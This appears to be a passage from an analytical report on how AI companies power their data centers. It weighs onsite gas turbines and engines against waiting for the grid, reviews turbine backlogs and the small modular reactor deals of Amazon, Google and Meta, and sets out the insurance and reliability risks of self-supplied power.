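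Other large companies have followed. Microsoft signed agreements for more than 5 GW of onsite capacity in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, which Holbrook and colleagues call historically the most reluctant of the big companies, plans 930 MW of off-grid, aircraft-derived turbines at one campus.

### Buying, renting and paying by contract

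SpaceX, Anthropic and Crusoe are buying turbines, so they pay early and keep any resale value. xAI rented its turbines in Memphis, which let it start sooner and return them later.

At Shackelford County and New Albany, a contractor finances and runs the plant, and the customer pays for power under a long-term contract. The customer avoids the cost of construction but still makes a large commitment. Many projects stall because lenders want a signed contract before they fund the plant, customers want a believable delivery date before they sign, and developers can't offer one until they have paid deposits on equipment. Anthropic first planned to buy power from OnePWR, which needed money to complete its generator orders, but Anthropic took over the orders instead.

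TechRadar's phrase about AI companies "funneling millions" into turbines and reactors greatly understates the spending on gas. At current prices, a single 4.25 MW engine costs $7 million to $9 million, and a single 34 MW turbine costs about $60 million. SpaceX's and Anthropic's planned purchases together come to about $6 billion. Installing all 75 GW of the generators that Holbrook and colleagues counted would cost well over $100 billion, though much of that money has not yet been paid and contractors will provide a good part of it.

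### What a month is worth

Self-supply pays if

months gained × monthly margin > extra cost of the plant + extra cost of its power

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant for a site with 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion. This is much more than the cost of 1 GW of engines, because the site also needs power for cooling, spare generators, and probably batteries and switchgear. A conservative case for self-supply assumes that a grid connection would have been free and that the plant becomes worthless the day the connection arrives.

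Once the company has paid for the plant, onsite power need not cost more than grid power. Rabobank assumes that gas will cost $4.00 to $4.50 per million British thermal units (Btu) and that an engine burns 8,000 to 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which puts fuel at $32 to $41 per megawatt-hour. Grid power costs $90 to $95, and the difference easily covers maintenance, so the extra cost of power can be set at zero. Rabobank's estimate for onsite power, $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, already includes the cost of the plant, so adding it to the $5 billion would count the plant twice.

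The margin is much harder to estimate. The low end of Rabobank's estimate for idle chips is $3 billion a year, or $250 million a month. Rabobank doesn't say what size of cluster it assumes, but the figure is reasonable for 1 GW. Pandey and colleagues estimate that renting out AI computing power brings in $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, and $3 billion would be a 30% margin on the lower figure.

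For comparison, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract for computing capacity through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. TechInsights (2026), a chip research firm, puts the whole lease at $45 billion and SpaceX's self-powered computing at 1 GW, though the lease may cover more or less than 1 GW.

| Monthly margin for 1 GW | Where it comes from | Months gained needed to recover $5 billion |
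|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Low end of Rabobank's idle-chip cost | 20 |
| $417 million | High end of Rabobank's idle-chip cost | 12 |
| $625 million | Half of what Anthropic pays SpaceX (the 50% margin is an assumption) | 8 |
| $7.5 billion | Holbrook and colleagues' $100 billion a year from selling AI output, at a 90% margin | Less than 1 |

If the data center and its power plant take two years to build and a grid connection would take four, the company gains 24 months. At the lowest margin, that time is worth $6 billion, which puts self-supply $1 billion ahead of waiting for the grid. If the connection would take only three years, the 12 months gained are worth $3 billion at that margin, and the company would do better to wait. At the higher margins, a 12-month gain is enough to at least break even.

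A company could also keep the plant permanently. Based on Rabobank's prices, onsite power costs $5 to $75 more per megawatt-hour than grid power. A site that draws 1 GW continuously would pay up to about $660 million extra a year, or $6.6 billion over ten years. If each month gained is worth $250 million, the company would need to gain 26 months to cover the maximum ten-year cost.

SemiAnalysis emphasizes the bottom row of the table, which is also the most doubtful. The figure is what a leading AI company can earn by selling its models' output, before the cost of developing the models, and it holds only if the output from another gigawatt would sell at today's prices. A developer that rents out computers earns far less. But self-supply that gains two years needs a margin of only $210 million a month to pay off.

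The calculation overstates the cost of waiting because it treats revenue from a delayed month as lost, when much of it is only postponed. A company that knows its power will come in 2030 can also wait until 2029 to buy its chips, and will probably get better ones. This matters a great deal for a developer with no tenant yet, but less for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which is short of computing power now and could lose customers to a rival.

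Onsite plants and the pipelines that supply them can also be late. Larger engines can take up to 24 months to arrive and another ten to install and test, which would reduce the time saved compared with a four-year grid wait to 14 months. The pipeline for OpenAI and Oracle's New Mexico campus was due in service on August 15, 2026. The pipeline company now says February 2027, while Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May. At the lowest margin, a delay of eight or nine months at a 1 GW site would cost about $2 billion.

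### The queue for turbines

The main objection to the developers' case is that they can't get the turbines soon enough. Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, reports that gas turbines ordered now will be delivered in 2032. AEP Ohio, which has one of the longest waits of any utility, expects to have power in late 2031. A developer there who ordered a large turbine today wouldn't get power any sooner than by waiting for the utility, and would still have to build the plant around the turbine.

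GE Vernova had a gas turbine backlog of 83 GW at the end of 2025. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the backlog had reached 116 GW by July and that the company was taking reservations for 2031. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW a year, and at that rate the backlog alone would take nearly five years to clear. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) reported that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put worldwide orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025, compared with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW.

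The big manufacturers are expanding cautiously. Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–30, and Mitsubishi has told investors to expect a 30% increase. GE Vernova's 24 GW only brings it back to its level of a decade ago. In late 2025, neither GE Vernova nor Siemens Energy planned to enlarge its factories. Both fear a repeat of the dot-com years, when GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001 and then saw orders collapse. Their suppliers are even more cautious. Four Western firms make most of the blades, which must survive extreme heat, and these firms are small enough that another collapse could ruin them.

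New suppliers are helping a little. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has orders from xAI for 1.9 GW of large turbines. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s as generators, a business that Udinmwen (2026) links to the long delays in getting grid power in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*. Boom's 200 MW in 2027 is about 0.2% of the 116 GW backlog.

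Substitutes are a better answer, and engines have eased the constraint most. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts or more, up from 12 a year earlier, and found that orders had shifted sharply from turbines to engines. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines, expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Robb describes developers turning to factory-built boilers with steam turbines, an old industrial technology. The boiler burns gas to make steam, so the plant needs no gas turbine, but it uses more fuel than a combined-cycle plant, which makes steam from its gas turbine's exhaust heat.

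Waits for engines could lengthen, as they did for turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect demand for behind-the-meter equipment at data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. INNIO's entire output in 2030 would cover about a fifth of that. If the forecast is right, engine makers will have to expand well beyond their current plans to prevent longer waits.

The objection therefore applies mainly to developers who want large turbines and haven't ordered them. This is a large group, since more than half of the planned projects in Martos's count have no named manufacturer. The objection doesn't affect the projects in the table above, which have their turbines or a place in the queue.

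The turbine queue also shows signs of easing. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes a slowdown in orders in November, although GE Vernova's order book for all its products had nearly doubled in a year to $197 billion, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Some buyers in the queue are speculators who have paid deposits on turbines without having a data center to put them in, and they are willing to sell. In the clearest public case, a delivery slot sold for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. A company that buys a slot from another buyer can get its turbines within a couple of years instead of five. Even if the 46% applied to the full installed cost of 1 GW of turbines, it would add about $900 million, or less than four months of the lowest margin in the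 example.

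## The case for small modular reactors and what companies have committed

No small modular reactor powers a data center in the United States yet. The earliest start date in AI companies' main deals with reactor developers is 2030, and most of the capacity would come years later. An AI company that needs power in 2028 has to get it from gas or the grid. Companies sign reactor deals to get low-carbon power in the 2030s, and they are paying some of the developers' costs now so that there will be reactors to buy.

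### What the buyers want

Reactors run day and night, as data centers do. X-energy, a reactor developer in Rockville, Maryland, expects its Xe-100 to produce 95% of its maximum output over a year. In the prospectus for its April 2026 stock market listing, the company compares this with 23% for solar and 33% for wind. Nobody has built an Xe-100, so the 95% is a design target. Operators would refuel the reactor while it runs, whereas large conventional reactors shut down to refuel every 18 to 24 months.

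A standard Xe-100 plant has four reactors of 80 MW each. X-energy argues that this gives the plant enough redundancy to run without grid backup. But if one reactor stops, the plant can deliver only 240 of its 320 MW, so an off-grid data center would have to cut its power use or buy a spare reactor. A spare reactor costs far more than the spare turbines a gas plant keeps.

The site can also be small. The emergency planning zone, where authorities must prepare to protect the public from an accident, extends 10 miles around a conventional US reactor. The Xe-100's developers expect a zone of 400 meters, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). A zone that size would cover about 1/1,600 of the area and make it much easier to put a reactor beside a data center.

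Trucks can deliver a reactor's fuel, so a reactor also avoids the kind of pipeline delay that is holding up OpenAI and Oracle's New Mexico campus. But most of the new designs need a type of uranium that few companies make.

Buyers also hope that a first order will help a developer build a factory. A developer with one order has to recover all its design and licensing costs from one customer, and its suppliers have little reason to invest in a production line unless the order is for a series of reactors. According to the trade magazine POWER, Google's 2024 agreement with the developer Kairos Power was in effect the first commitment by a US company to a series of SMRs. The buyer takes on some of the developer's risk in return for an early place in the queue if the reactors work.

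Amazon presents its plant in Washington state as part of its effort to cut carbon emissions. Gas plants make such goals harder to reach, so a company installing gas engines this decade has a reason to look for cleaner power in the next.

### Four kinds of reactor

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which usually boils water to drive a steam turbine. The main designs differ in what carries the heat out of the core and in how much of their uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Conventional US reactors use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235. High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, has between 5% and 20%, so a small core can hold more energy.

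| Coolant | Example | How it works | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | NuScale | Water under high pressure, as in most large reactors | Conventional, under 5% |
| Helium gas | X-energy's Xe-100 | Gas flows through a bed of fuel pebbles and makes steam at 565°C | HALEU at 15.5% |
| Molten salt | Kairos Power's Hermes 2 | Liquid fluoride salt flows past fuel pebbles at low pressure | HALEU |
| Liquid sodium | TerraPower's Natrium, Oklo's Aurora | Liquid metal carries the heat at low pressure | HALEU; Oklo also plans to use recycled fuel |

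Water-cooled SMRs benefit from decades of experience with larger reactors and an established fuel supply. Reactors cooled by molten salt or sodium don't need a thick, high-pressure vessel, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. X-energy and Kairos both use fuel made of tiny uranium particles coated in layers of carbon and ceramic that trap radioactive material. X-energy's main argument for the 400-meter zone is that, by its account, this fuel can't melt at the temperatures the reactor could reach.

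The developers that Amazon, Google and Meta have backed all need HALEU. Until recently, a Russian state company was the only commercial supplier. X-energy has now signed long-term enrichment agreements with two US companies, Centrus Energy and General Matter (*X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects*, Nuclear News, 2026). X-energy also has to make the enriched uranium into fuel pebbles. Its first factory for this is due by the first half of 2028 and can supply 11 reactors. The company's first two US plants could have up to 16 reactors in total, so it would need the second factory it plans on the same site.

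### What Amazon, Google and Meta have agreed to

Amazon's best-known payment bought shares in X-energy. In October 2024 X-energy announced a funding round of about $500 million, "anchored by" Amazon, to complete the reactor's design and licensing and fund part of the fuel factory. The round later grew to $700 million. Only part of that sum came from Amazon, since Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, and several funds also invested.

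Amazon is also paying for early work on Cascade, a plant that the public power agency Energy Northwest wants to build near Richland, Washington. Cascade would start with four Xe-100s and could grow to 12, or 960 MW. As of November 30, Amazon had a right to buy power from the first 320 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). That gives a lender less assurance than a commitment to buy would. When the deal was new, Energy Intelligence's *Newbuild* reported that a power purchase agreement, not yet final, would help the project attract a government loan.

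Amazon and X-energy have a much larger target of more than 5 GW by 2039, which would require more than 60 reactors. The Next Web's *Amazon-backed nuclear startup X-Energy raises $1.02 billion in IPO* (2026) calls this a "binding commitment" to buy, but X-energy's prospectus calls it "options". The prospectus is more reliable because the company can be sued for misleading statements in it.

Google's agreement with Kairos Power is for 500 MW by 2035, starting with the Hermes 2 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, will buy up to 50 MW from the plant. Kairos says the power will go to the TVA grid, which supplies Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. TVA and Kairos haven't disclosed the contract's length, its full pricing or who bears which risks. Camacho (2025) noted in *Google, TVA and Kairos Power launch advanced nuclear partnership*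 that there was "not much energy on the table yet".

Meta made two reactor deals in January 2026. Under the first, it will prepay for power from a campus that Oklo plans to build in Pike County, Ohio. Oklo intends to spend the money on nuclear fuel and the first phase of the project (Oklo, 2026), but hasn't published the amount. The campus could have 16 reactors of 75 MW each, for a total of 1.2 GW.

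In the second deal, Meta is funding early development of two TerraPower reactors and has rights to energy from up to six more. TerraPower had yet to choose a site in January, according to Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). The first two reactors would produce 690 MW from 2032 at the earliest, and Energy Digital (2026) reports that the other six could add 2.1 GW by 2035. At 345 MW, each reactor is slightly above the usual size limit for an SMR, but this report includes them because the industry generally groups them with SMRs.

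| Deal | Money up front | Power contract or right to buy | Full plan | First power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and X-energy, Richland, Washington | Part of a $700 million funding round; early development costs, amount undisclosed | Right to buy from the first 320 MW | Over 5 GW by 2039, mostly at sites not yet named | 2030s |
| Google and Kairos, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Undisclosed | TVA buys up to 50 MW | 500 MW by 2035 | 2030 |
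| Meta and Oklo, Pike County, Ohio | Prepayment, amount undisclosed | Prepaid power, quantity undisclosed | 1.2 GW by 2034 | About 2030 |
| Meta and TerraPower, no site as of January 2026 | Early development costs, amount undisclosed | Rights to energy from up to six further reactors | 2.8 GW by 2035 | 2032 |

The full plans add up to about 9.5 GW. That total excludes Microsoft's deal to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island and Meta's deal with the power company Vistra, because both involve existing large reactors. Only TVA's 50 MW is clearly covered by a power purchase agreement, and TVA will pay for that power only when it arrives. Most of the rest consists of options and targets that the buyers can abandon at little cost.

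None of these deals appear in Howden's findings or in the headline and key points of the TechRadar story. The story's "millions" is a reasonable description of what AI companies are known to have put into reactors, though it greatly understates the spending on gas. The largest published sum is the $700 million that Amazon and others invested in X-energy.

These deals also do little to help a data center avoid the grid. Hermes 2 will feed TVA's grid, and Amazon describes Cascade as a new source of energy for the grid. Pike County is more than 60 miles from Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, so power from Oklo's reactors would presumably have to reach the campus through the grid.

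### From application to operation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. A developer usually spends years discussing its design with NRC staff before it applies. Under the two-step process that X-energy's first customer is using, the owner applies for a construction permit for a particular site. Staff check that the application is complete, then review the plant's safety and environmental effects. If the NRC grants the permit, the owner can build the plant, but it needs a separate operating license before it can load fuel. The owner then tests the reactor at low power and gradually raises it to full output. A developer can also have its design approved separately, so the NRC doesn't have to review it again for every site.

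The first part of this process has become faster. Dow, the chemical company, applied in March 2025 to build four Xe-100s at its Seadrift site in Texas. In August 2026 X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, expected a permit in the first half of 2027, but the NRC issued it in November 2026. The NRC (2026) calls it the third construction permit for an advanced reactor in 2026. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) connects the Dow permit with hopes for a nuclear comeback, but adds that costs are still high and some projects are in trouble.

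| Project | Where it stood in late 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower's first plant, Kemmerer, Wyoming (not for Meta) | Construction permit issued in March; under construction | Operating license; completion expected in 2030 |
| Kairos's Hermes 2, for TVA and Google | Construction permits issued; ground broken | Operating license; start planned for 2030 |
| X-energy's plant for Dow, Texas | Construction permit issued in November | Dow's decision to build; operating license; start in the early 2030s |
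| Cascade, for Amazon | Design work; no application to the NRC | Application due in the first half of 2027 |
| Oklo's first reactor, Idaho | Department of Energy approved a preliminary safety analysis | Further approvals; construction |
| Oklo's Ohio campus, for Meta | Land bought; early site work scheduled for 2026 | NRC licensing; construction |
| TerraPower's plants for Meta | No site as of January | Site choice, licensing and construction |

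TerraPower's permit was the first the NRC had issued for a commercial power reactor not cooled by ordinary water, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026). TerraPower started building the non-nuclear parts of the plant in June 2024, so its schedule allows about six years from then to completion.

Cascade is very unlikely to be ready before about 2033. If Energy Northwest applies in mid-2027 and the review takes 18 months, as Dow's did, the permit will come around the end of 2028. TerraPower, which began site work early, still expects to need about four more years after its permit. Faster reviews wouldn't bring Cascade's date forward much. MarketBeat's *X-Energy Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports Sell as saying that the customer controls the timing of the application and that the regulatory review doesn't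 determine the project's schedule.

Hermes 2 may have a more practical licensing problem. World Nuclear News' *Google, Kairos Power, TVA announce collaboration* reports that the NRC's original permits were for two reactors that would each produce 35 MW of heat. T&D World's *Kairos Power's Hermes 2 Plant to Deliver 50 MW of Energy* (2025) reports that Kairos has since decided to build one reactor that will generate 50 MW of electricity, up from 28 MW. A reactor turns less than half of its heat into electricity, so the new one must produce over 100 MW of heat, and Kairos presumably needs an amended permit. In the project's favor, Kairos is already building a smaller test reactor next door and has broken ground on Hermes 2 itself.

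Oklo's target of about 2030 for Ohio looks the least likely to be met. In 2022 the NRC rejected its application for a 1.5 MW version of the Aurora, and the reactor it now plans is 50 times as powerful. Hoodline's *Meta's Big Nuclear Bet Inches Toward Pike County Reality After DOE Greenlight* (2026) reported in June that the Department of Energy had approved the preliminary safety analysis for Oklo's Idaho reactor. That approval is for a reactor in a federal pilot program and doesn't license a commercial campus in Ohio. To meet its target, Oklo would have to finish in the same year as TerraPower, which already has a permit and a two-year head start on construction.

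### What could be running by 2030

Even if every developer keeps to its schedule, very little SMR capacity will serve data centers by the end of 2030. Hermes 2 would provide 50 MW. Oklo plans to expand its Ohio campus in steps from 2030 until it reaches 1.2 GW in 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. If it adds the same amount each year, about 240 MW would be running at the end of 2030. Together, the two projects would provide about 290 MW, which is about 0.3% of the 110 GW in Howden's estimate and roughly a sixth of the gas generator capacity that Anthropic bought in a single order.

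TerraPower's Wyoming plant could add 345 MW to the grid that year, but it isn't being built for a data center. All 9.5 GW in the companies' plans would be less than 9% of Howden's figure, and the last of it isn't due until 2039. Even that percentage overstates the reactors' contribution, since Howden's estimate is for off-grid power and most of these reactors would feed the grid.

Some reactor developers accept that reactors alone can't meet AI's power needs. Simon Irish runs Terrestrial Energy, which designs molten-salt reactors. In *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs* (2026), he argues that no single source of power is fast, reliable and large enough, and he recommends investing in transmission and flexible demand as well.

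### What they might cost

Cost ended the best-known attempt to build SMRs in the United States. A group of community-owned utilities in Utah and neighboring states planned to put six water-cooled NuScale reactors, totaling 462 MW, at a federal laboratory in Idaho. In January 2023 the partners raised the estimated cost from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion and the target price of power from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies. They blamed higher interest rates and more expensive materials such as steel. Too few utilities signed up, and the partners canceled the project that November, even though the reactors would have used conventional fuel and the NRC had already certified an earlier version of the design.

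Suppliers reply that the first unit of any reactor is expensive and later ones get cheaper. X-energy points to the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two large reactors of a design new to the country cost more than $16 billion each and were finished seven years late. The second reportedly cost about 20% less than the first. X-energy also cites the Department of Energy and industry experts as saying that building the same design many times could save more than 30%. Kairos hopes to keep the cost of its mistakes low by building a series of test units and demonstration reactors before its commercial plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

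The available figures cover very different things, but dividing each by the plant's capacity gives a rough comparison.

| Plant | Cost | Per kW | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, Idaho | $9.3 billion for 462 MW | About $20,000 | Last estimate before cancellation |
| Vogtle, Georgia (large reactors) | Over $16 billion for each unit of about 1,100 MW | Over $14,000 | Actual cost |
| X-energy's plant for Dow | $4.3 billion for 320 MW | About $13,400 | Federal funding plus the private share |
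| TerraPower and Oklo, for Meta | Over $14 billion for 1.89 GW | Over $7,400 | BloombergNEF estimate |
| Gas engines | n/a | $1,700–2,000 | Installed cost, from Pandey and colleagues |

The figure for Dow's plant is an inference. Sell said in August that federal support for the project would reach roughly $2.15 billion, which X-energy and its partners have to match, for a total of about $4.3 billion. Some of that money pays for design work and a fuel factory, which later plants won't have to pay for again. But $4.3 billion isn't guaranteed to be enough. The government had reimbursed X-energy for only about $438 million by the end of 2025, so most of the federal money is still to come.

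BloombergNEF's estimate, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deals Need $14 Billion in New Reactors, BloombergNEF Says* (2026), is about half of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, which looks low for two companies that have never finished a commercial reactor. Repeat orders alone may not bring costs down to the estimate, because taking 30% off the NuScale figure still leaves about $14,000 per kilowatt.

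If the owner borrows at 7% over 30 years and the reactor runs 95% of the time, each $1,000 per kilowatt of construction cost adds about $10 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. Construction would add a little over $70 per megawatt-hour at BloombergNEF's figure and about $140 at Vogtle's, before fuel and staff. Reactors could compete with onsite gas, which Rabobank puts at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, at the lower figure, but would probably cost as much as the most expensive gas power at the higher one. Federal tax credits would reduce the cost in either case.

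AI companies can afford to pay more than the utilities in Utah could. For a data center that draws 1 GW, an extra $50 per megawatt-hour comes to about $440 million a year, far less than the cost of leaving the site idle. The NuScale cancellation is therefore weaker evidence against Amazon's or Meta's plans than it first appears, at least on price. Delay is a bigger danger to those plans than price. If Cascade ran seven years late, as Vogtle did, it would open around 2040.

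Contracts can determine who pays when costs rise. X-energy licenses its technology and doesn't plan to build or own the plants, so the owner or its contractors would pay for most overruns. TerraPower has signed an agreement for Hyundai Engineering & Construction to build up to eight of its reactors, with guarantees on completion, price and performance. Firm guarantees would protect the buyer from the kind of cost increase that ended the Utah project, though a builder that accepts this risk will normally charge for it.

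Savings from repetition also depend on somebody building the first plant. Sell calls Cascade a "fast follower" of the Dow project, which means Amazon expects to benefit from what Dow learns. But Dow hasn't decided to build, and plans to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027. If Dow pulls out, Cascade could become the first Xe-100 plant, and its backers would face the first-unit costs they had hoped Dow would bear.

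## The insurers' case that self-supply moves risk onto the data center

When a utility's turbine breaks down, the utility pays for the repair, and other power stations usually make up the lost output within seconds. A data center that owns its only power plant has to pay for the repair and may also lose income from its computers. The insurance broker Brown & Brown argues in *Powering the Future of Digital Infrastructure* that companies supplying data centers this way become "quasi-utilities" and take on risks that electricity companies used to bear.

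Self-supply moves only some risk onto the data center. A data center on the grid already bears most of its own lost income from outages, because utilities' terms of service usually limit what they owe customers. Self-supply adds the risks of building, fueling and repairing a power plant. A contractor that owns the plant takes on some of these risks, but only as far as its contract requires and its finances allow.

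### The risks in Howden's report

Lisay summarizes Howden's findings as linking on-site generation with "new energy risks". Lisay also says the power shortage results in construction delays of up to 72 months and "coverage gaps" in insurance. The article's keywords include insurance for behind-the-meter power and non-damage business interruption (income lost without damage to anything insured). Insurance Business chose the keywords, but they are a fair hint at which gaps Howden meant.

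This list is short and general, and the 72 months is an odd item to count against self-supply, because developers build their own plants largely to avoid that kind of delay. Howden's page on environmental liability, which is separate from the November findings, lists fuel storage and generators as possible sources of pollution at data centers. Other brokers, insurers and law firms have described the risks of private power plants in more detail.

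### Late and unfinished plants

A private power plant adds possible causes of delay for a data center. The turbines, transformers, gas pipeline and air permit all have to be ready, and if one isn't, the computers sit idle. Marsh's *Powering the data surge* warns that alternative power brings its own capital costs, workforce logistics and operational risks.

Kathryn Burke of Marsh forecast in Arshad's article that 50% to 60% of data center projects will run late, measured against developers' plans to finish in one to two years. Her forecast covers data centers in general, so it doesn't show that self-supplied ones do worse.

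The broker Gallagher adds in a report that equipment now spends longer in transit and in other companies' warehouses, which it regards as a growing cause of delay. If a forklift damages a large transformer in a warehouse, replacing it can take two to four years.

Some of the new power plants will never open. Insurance Insider US's *Powering the data center boom presents novel insurance risks* reports that Marsh's Kolodner warned that insurers need to check who is behind the new plants. This seems sensible because many of the largest projects belong to companies that have never built a data center.

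### Breakdowns and spare parts

Brown & Brown lists turbines, engines, fuel cells, transformers and switchgear as equipment that can break down, and links this risk to dependence on suppliers. Replacements for cracked turbine blades come from the same few manufacturers that supply blades for new turbines, so the shortage that delays deliveries of new turbines can also delay repairs.

Aon's *Managing Technological Risk in the Age of Advanced Gas Turbines* warns that the latest turbines bring new operational risks and may be harder to insure. New models have run for fewer hours, so insurers have less evidence for judging their risks. However, most of the machines data centers are buying are small turbines and engines of established designs. The warning applies more to utilities' large combined-cycle plants and to new designs such as Boom Supersonic's turbine.

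The broker Lockton reports that most data center losses are small and come from equipment faults, cooling problems and electrical failures. But even a minor incident can cost far more in lost business than in repairs. Suppose a site with no spares loses a 34 MW turbine worth about $60 million. At the lowest margin in the earlier example, $250 million a month for 1 GW, the computers the turbine powered would have earned $8.5 million a month. After seven months without a replacement, the lost income would be about equal to the price of the turbine.

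A power failure can also damage the computers. According to Leader's Edge (2026), an insurance magazine, equipment can overheat and be permanently damaged within minutes of losing cooling. S&P Global (2026) notes that a rack of AI chips can give off almost a megawatt of heat, so even a short loss of cooling can be catastrophic. The danger is greatest when the cooling fails but the chips keep running on backup power, because chips that stop along with the cooling no longer produce heat.

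S&P Global also warns that AI training runs are hard to save when the power fails. Developers normally save a run's progress at intervals, so in an outage they lose the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart.

### Fuel interruption

Most gas plants store no gas on site and burn it as the pipeline delivers it. If the pressure drops too far, every turbine stops. Pipeline companies sell "firm" service, which reserves space in the pipe, and cheaper "interruptible" service, which they can cut when other customers need the space. Firm service doesn't help if there is no gas to put in the pipe. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze gas wells and processing equipment, and many power plants ran short of fuel when people most needed heating.

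A regulator or court can also shut down a plant that has plenty of fuel. *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026), by Bracewell, a law firm that represents policyholders, warns that new rules on emissions or power use could force changes at a data center and start a dispute over whether its insurance covers the cost. Opponents of xAI's turbines in Mississippi are already in court over permits. If they won an order to shut turbines down, xAI would lose power without damage to its equipment.

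### Power swings from AI workloads

When thousands of chips train an AI model, they all calculate for a moment, pause together to exchange results, and then calculate again, so the whole campus's power use can rise and fall within a fraction of a second. It can drop much further when a training run stops.

On a large grid, hundreds of heavy spinning generators share each swing in demand, so each one is affected only slightly. A private plant has only a few machines. A jump in demand slows their shafts until the controls can add fuel, and a drop speeds them up. Repeated swings twist the shafts and heat and cool the metal, which can cause cracks over time. If the swings match the rate at which a shaft naturally twists back and forth, the stress builds with each swing.

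Malik (2026), in *AI’s Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are already malfunctioning or wearing out because of rapid swings in demand. ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb* describes the same danger to gas engines and turbines. According to the article, lithium-ion batteries can absorb the swings, but they have a short useful life, and responding quickly enough requires technology that few companies sell yet.

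Generac, which makes generators and batteries, is more optimistic. In Larson (2026), *Spiky AI Loads Are Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power*, Generac's Brad Witter recommends batteries with grid-forming inverters. An inverter turns a battery's direct current into the alternating current the site uses. A grid-forming inverter also sets the voltage and frequency itself, so it can respond to a swing in demand before the turbines have to. Operators can also program the chips to change their power use more gradually, though this slows the chips or wastes energy.

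Insurance may not pay for this kind of damage, because equipment breakdown policies generally cover sudden failures and exclude gradual wear. If a blade snaps after a year of power swings, the insurer may attribute the failure to wear and reject the owner's breakdown claim.

### One fire reaching both the plant and the servers

A private power plant puts high-pressure gas, lubricating oil and often large batteries on the same campus as billions of dollars' worth of chips. An explosion there, unlike one at a distant power station, could reach the data center. Even a fire that stays inside the plant can shut down everything it supplies.

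Brown and Severs (2026), in *Data centre fires are increasing risk for insurers*, report a marked increase in data center fires, though they are writing about data centers generally. Smoke can cause damage far from the flames. The insurer Zurich's *Data Center Risks Right Now* (2026) says that even a puff of dust or a welder's spark can have outsized consequences in a working data hall.

A single storm can also hit both the data center and its power station. Rosanes's September article cites the insurer FM's figure that 64% of US data center capacity under construction in 2026 is outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia, and many new projects are going to areas where tornadoes and hail are common. A tornado that hit a data center would probably spare a distant power station but might destroy one on the same campus.

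Careful design reduces this risk considerably. Owners can put the plant several hundred meters from the data halls, separate the turbines with firewalls and split the gas supply into sections that they can shut off independently. Spacing the buildings this far apart takes land, which rural campuses usually have.

### How many spare turbines are enough

A simple calculation shows why private plants need spares. Suppose that a site needs ten turbines and that each is available 95% of the time, after allowing for breakdowns and maintenance. If the turbines fail independently, all ten are available together

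0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. With twelve installed, the site has enough power when all twelve are available, when one is out or when two are out:

0.95¹² + 12 × 0.95¹¹ × 0.05 + 66 × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05² ≈ 98%

There are 12 ways to have one turbine out and 66 ways to have two out. The site is short of power for the remaining 2% of the time, or about 171 hours a year.

| Turbines installed | Time with at least ten available | Hours short per year |
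|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 3,515 |
| 11 | 89.8% | 893 |
| 12 | 98.0% | 171 |
| 13 | 99.7% | 27 |
| 14 | 99.96% | 4 |
| 15 | 99.995% | 0.5 |

The average US grid connection is down for about six hours a year, so this plant needs 14 turbines to be down for less time than that. At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, each spare 30 MW turbine costs $51 million to $60 million.

The 171 hours are less serious than they sound, because the site rarely loses all power. For about 152 of those hours, nine turbines are running and the site has 90% of the power it needs. If the operator can slow some of the computers down, the site loses the equivalent of about 19 hours of computing at full power over the year, or 0.2%. Operators can also schedule maintenance so that two turbines are never serviced at once, which the calculation doesn't take into account.

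Scarce parts, however, increase the time the site is short of power. If one of the twelve turbines spends six months waiting for a part, the site is short for about 446 hours in that time, instead of the usual 86.

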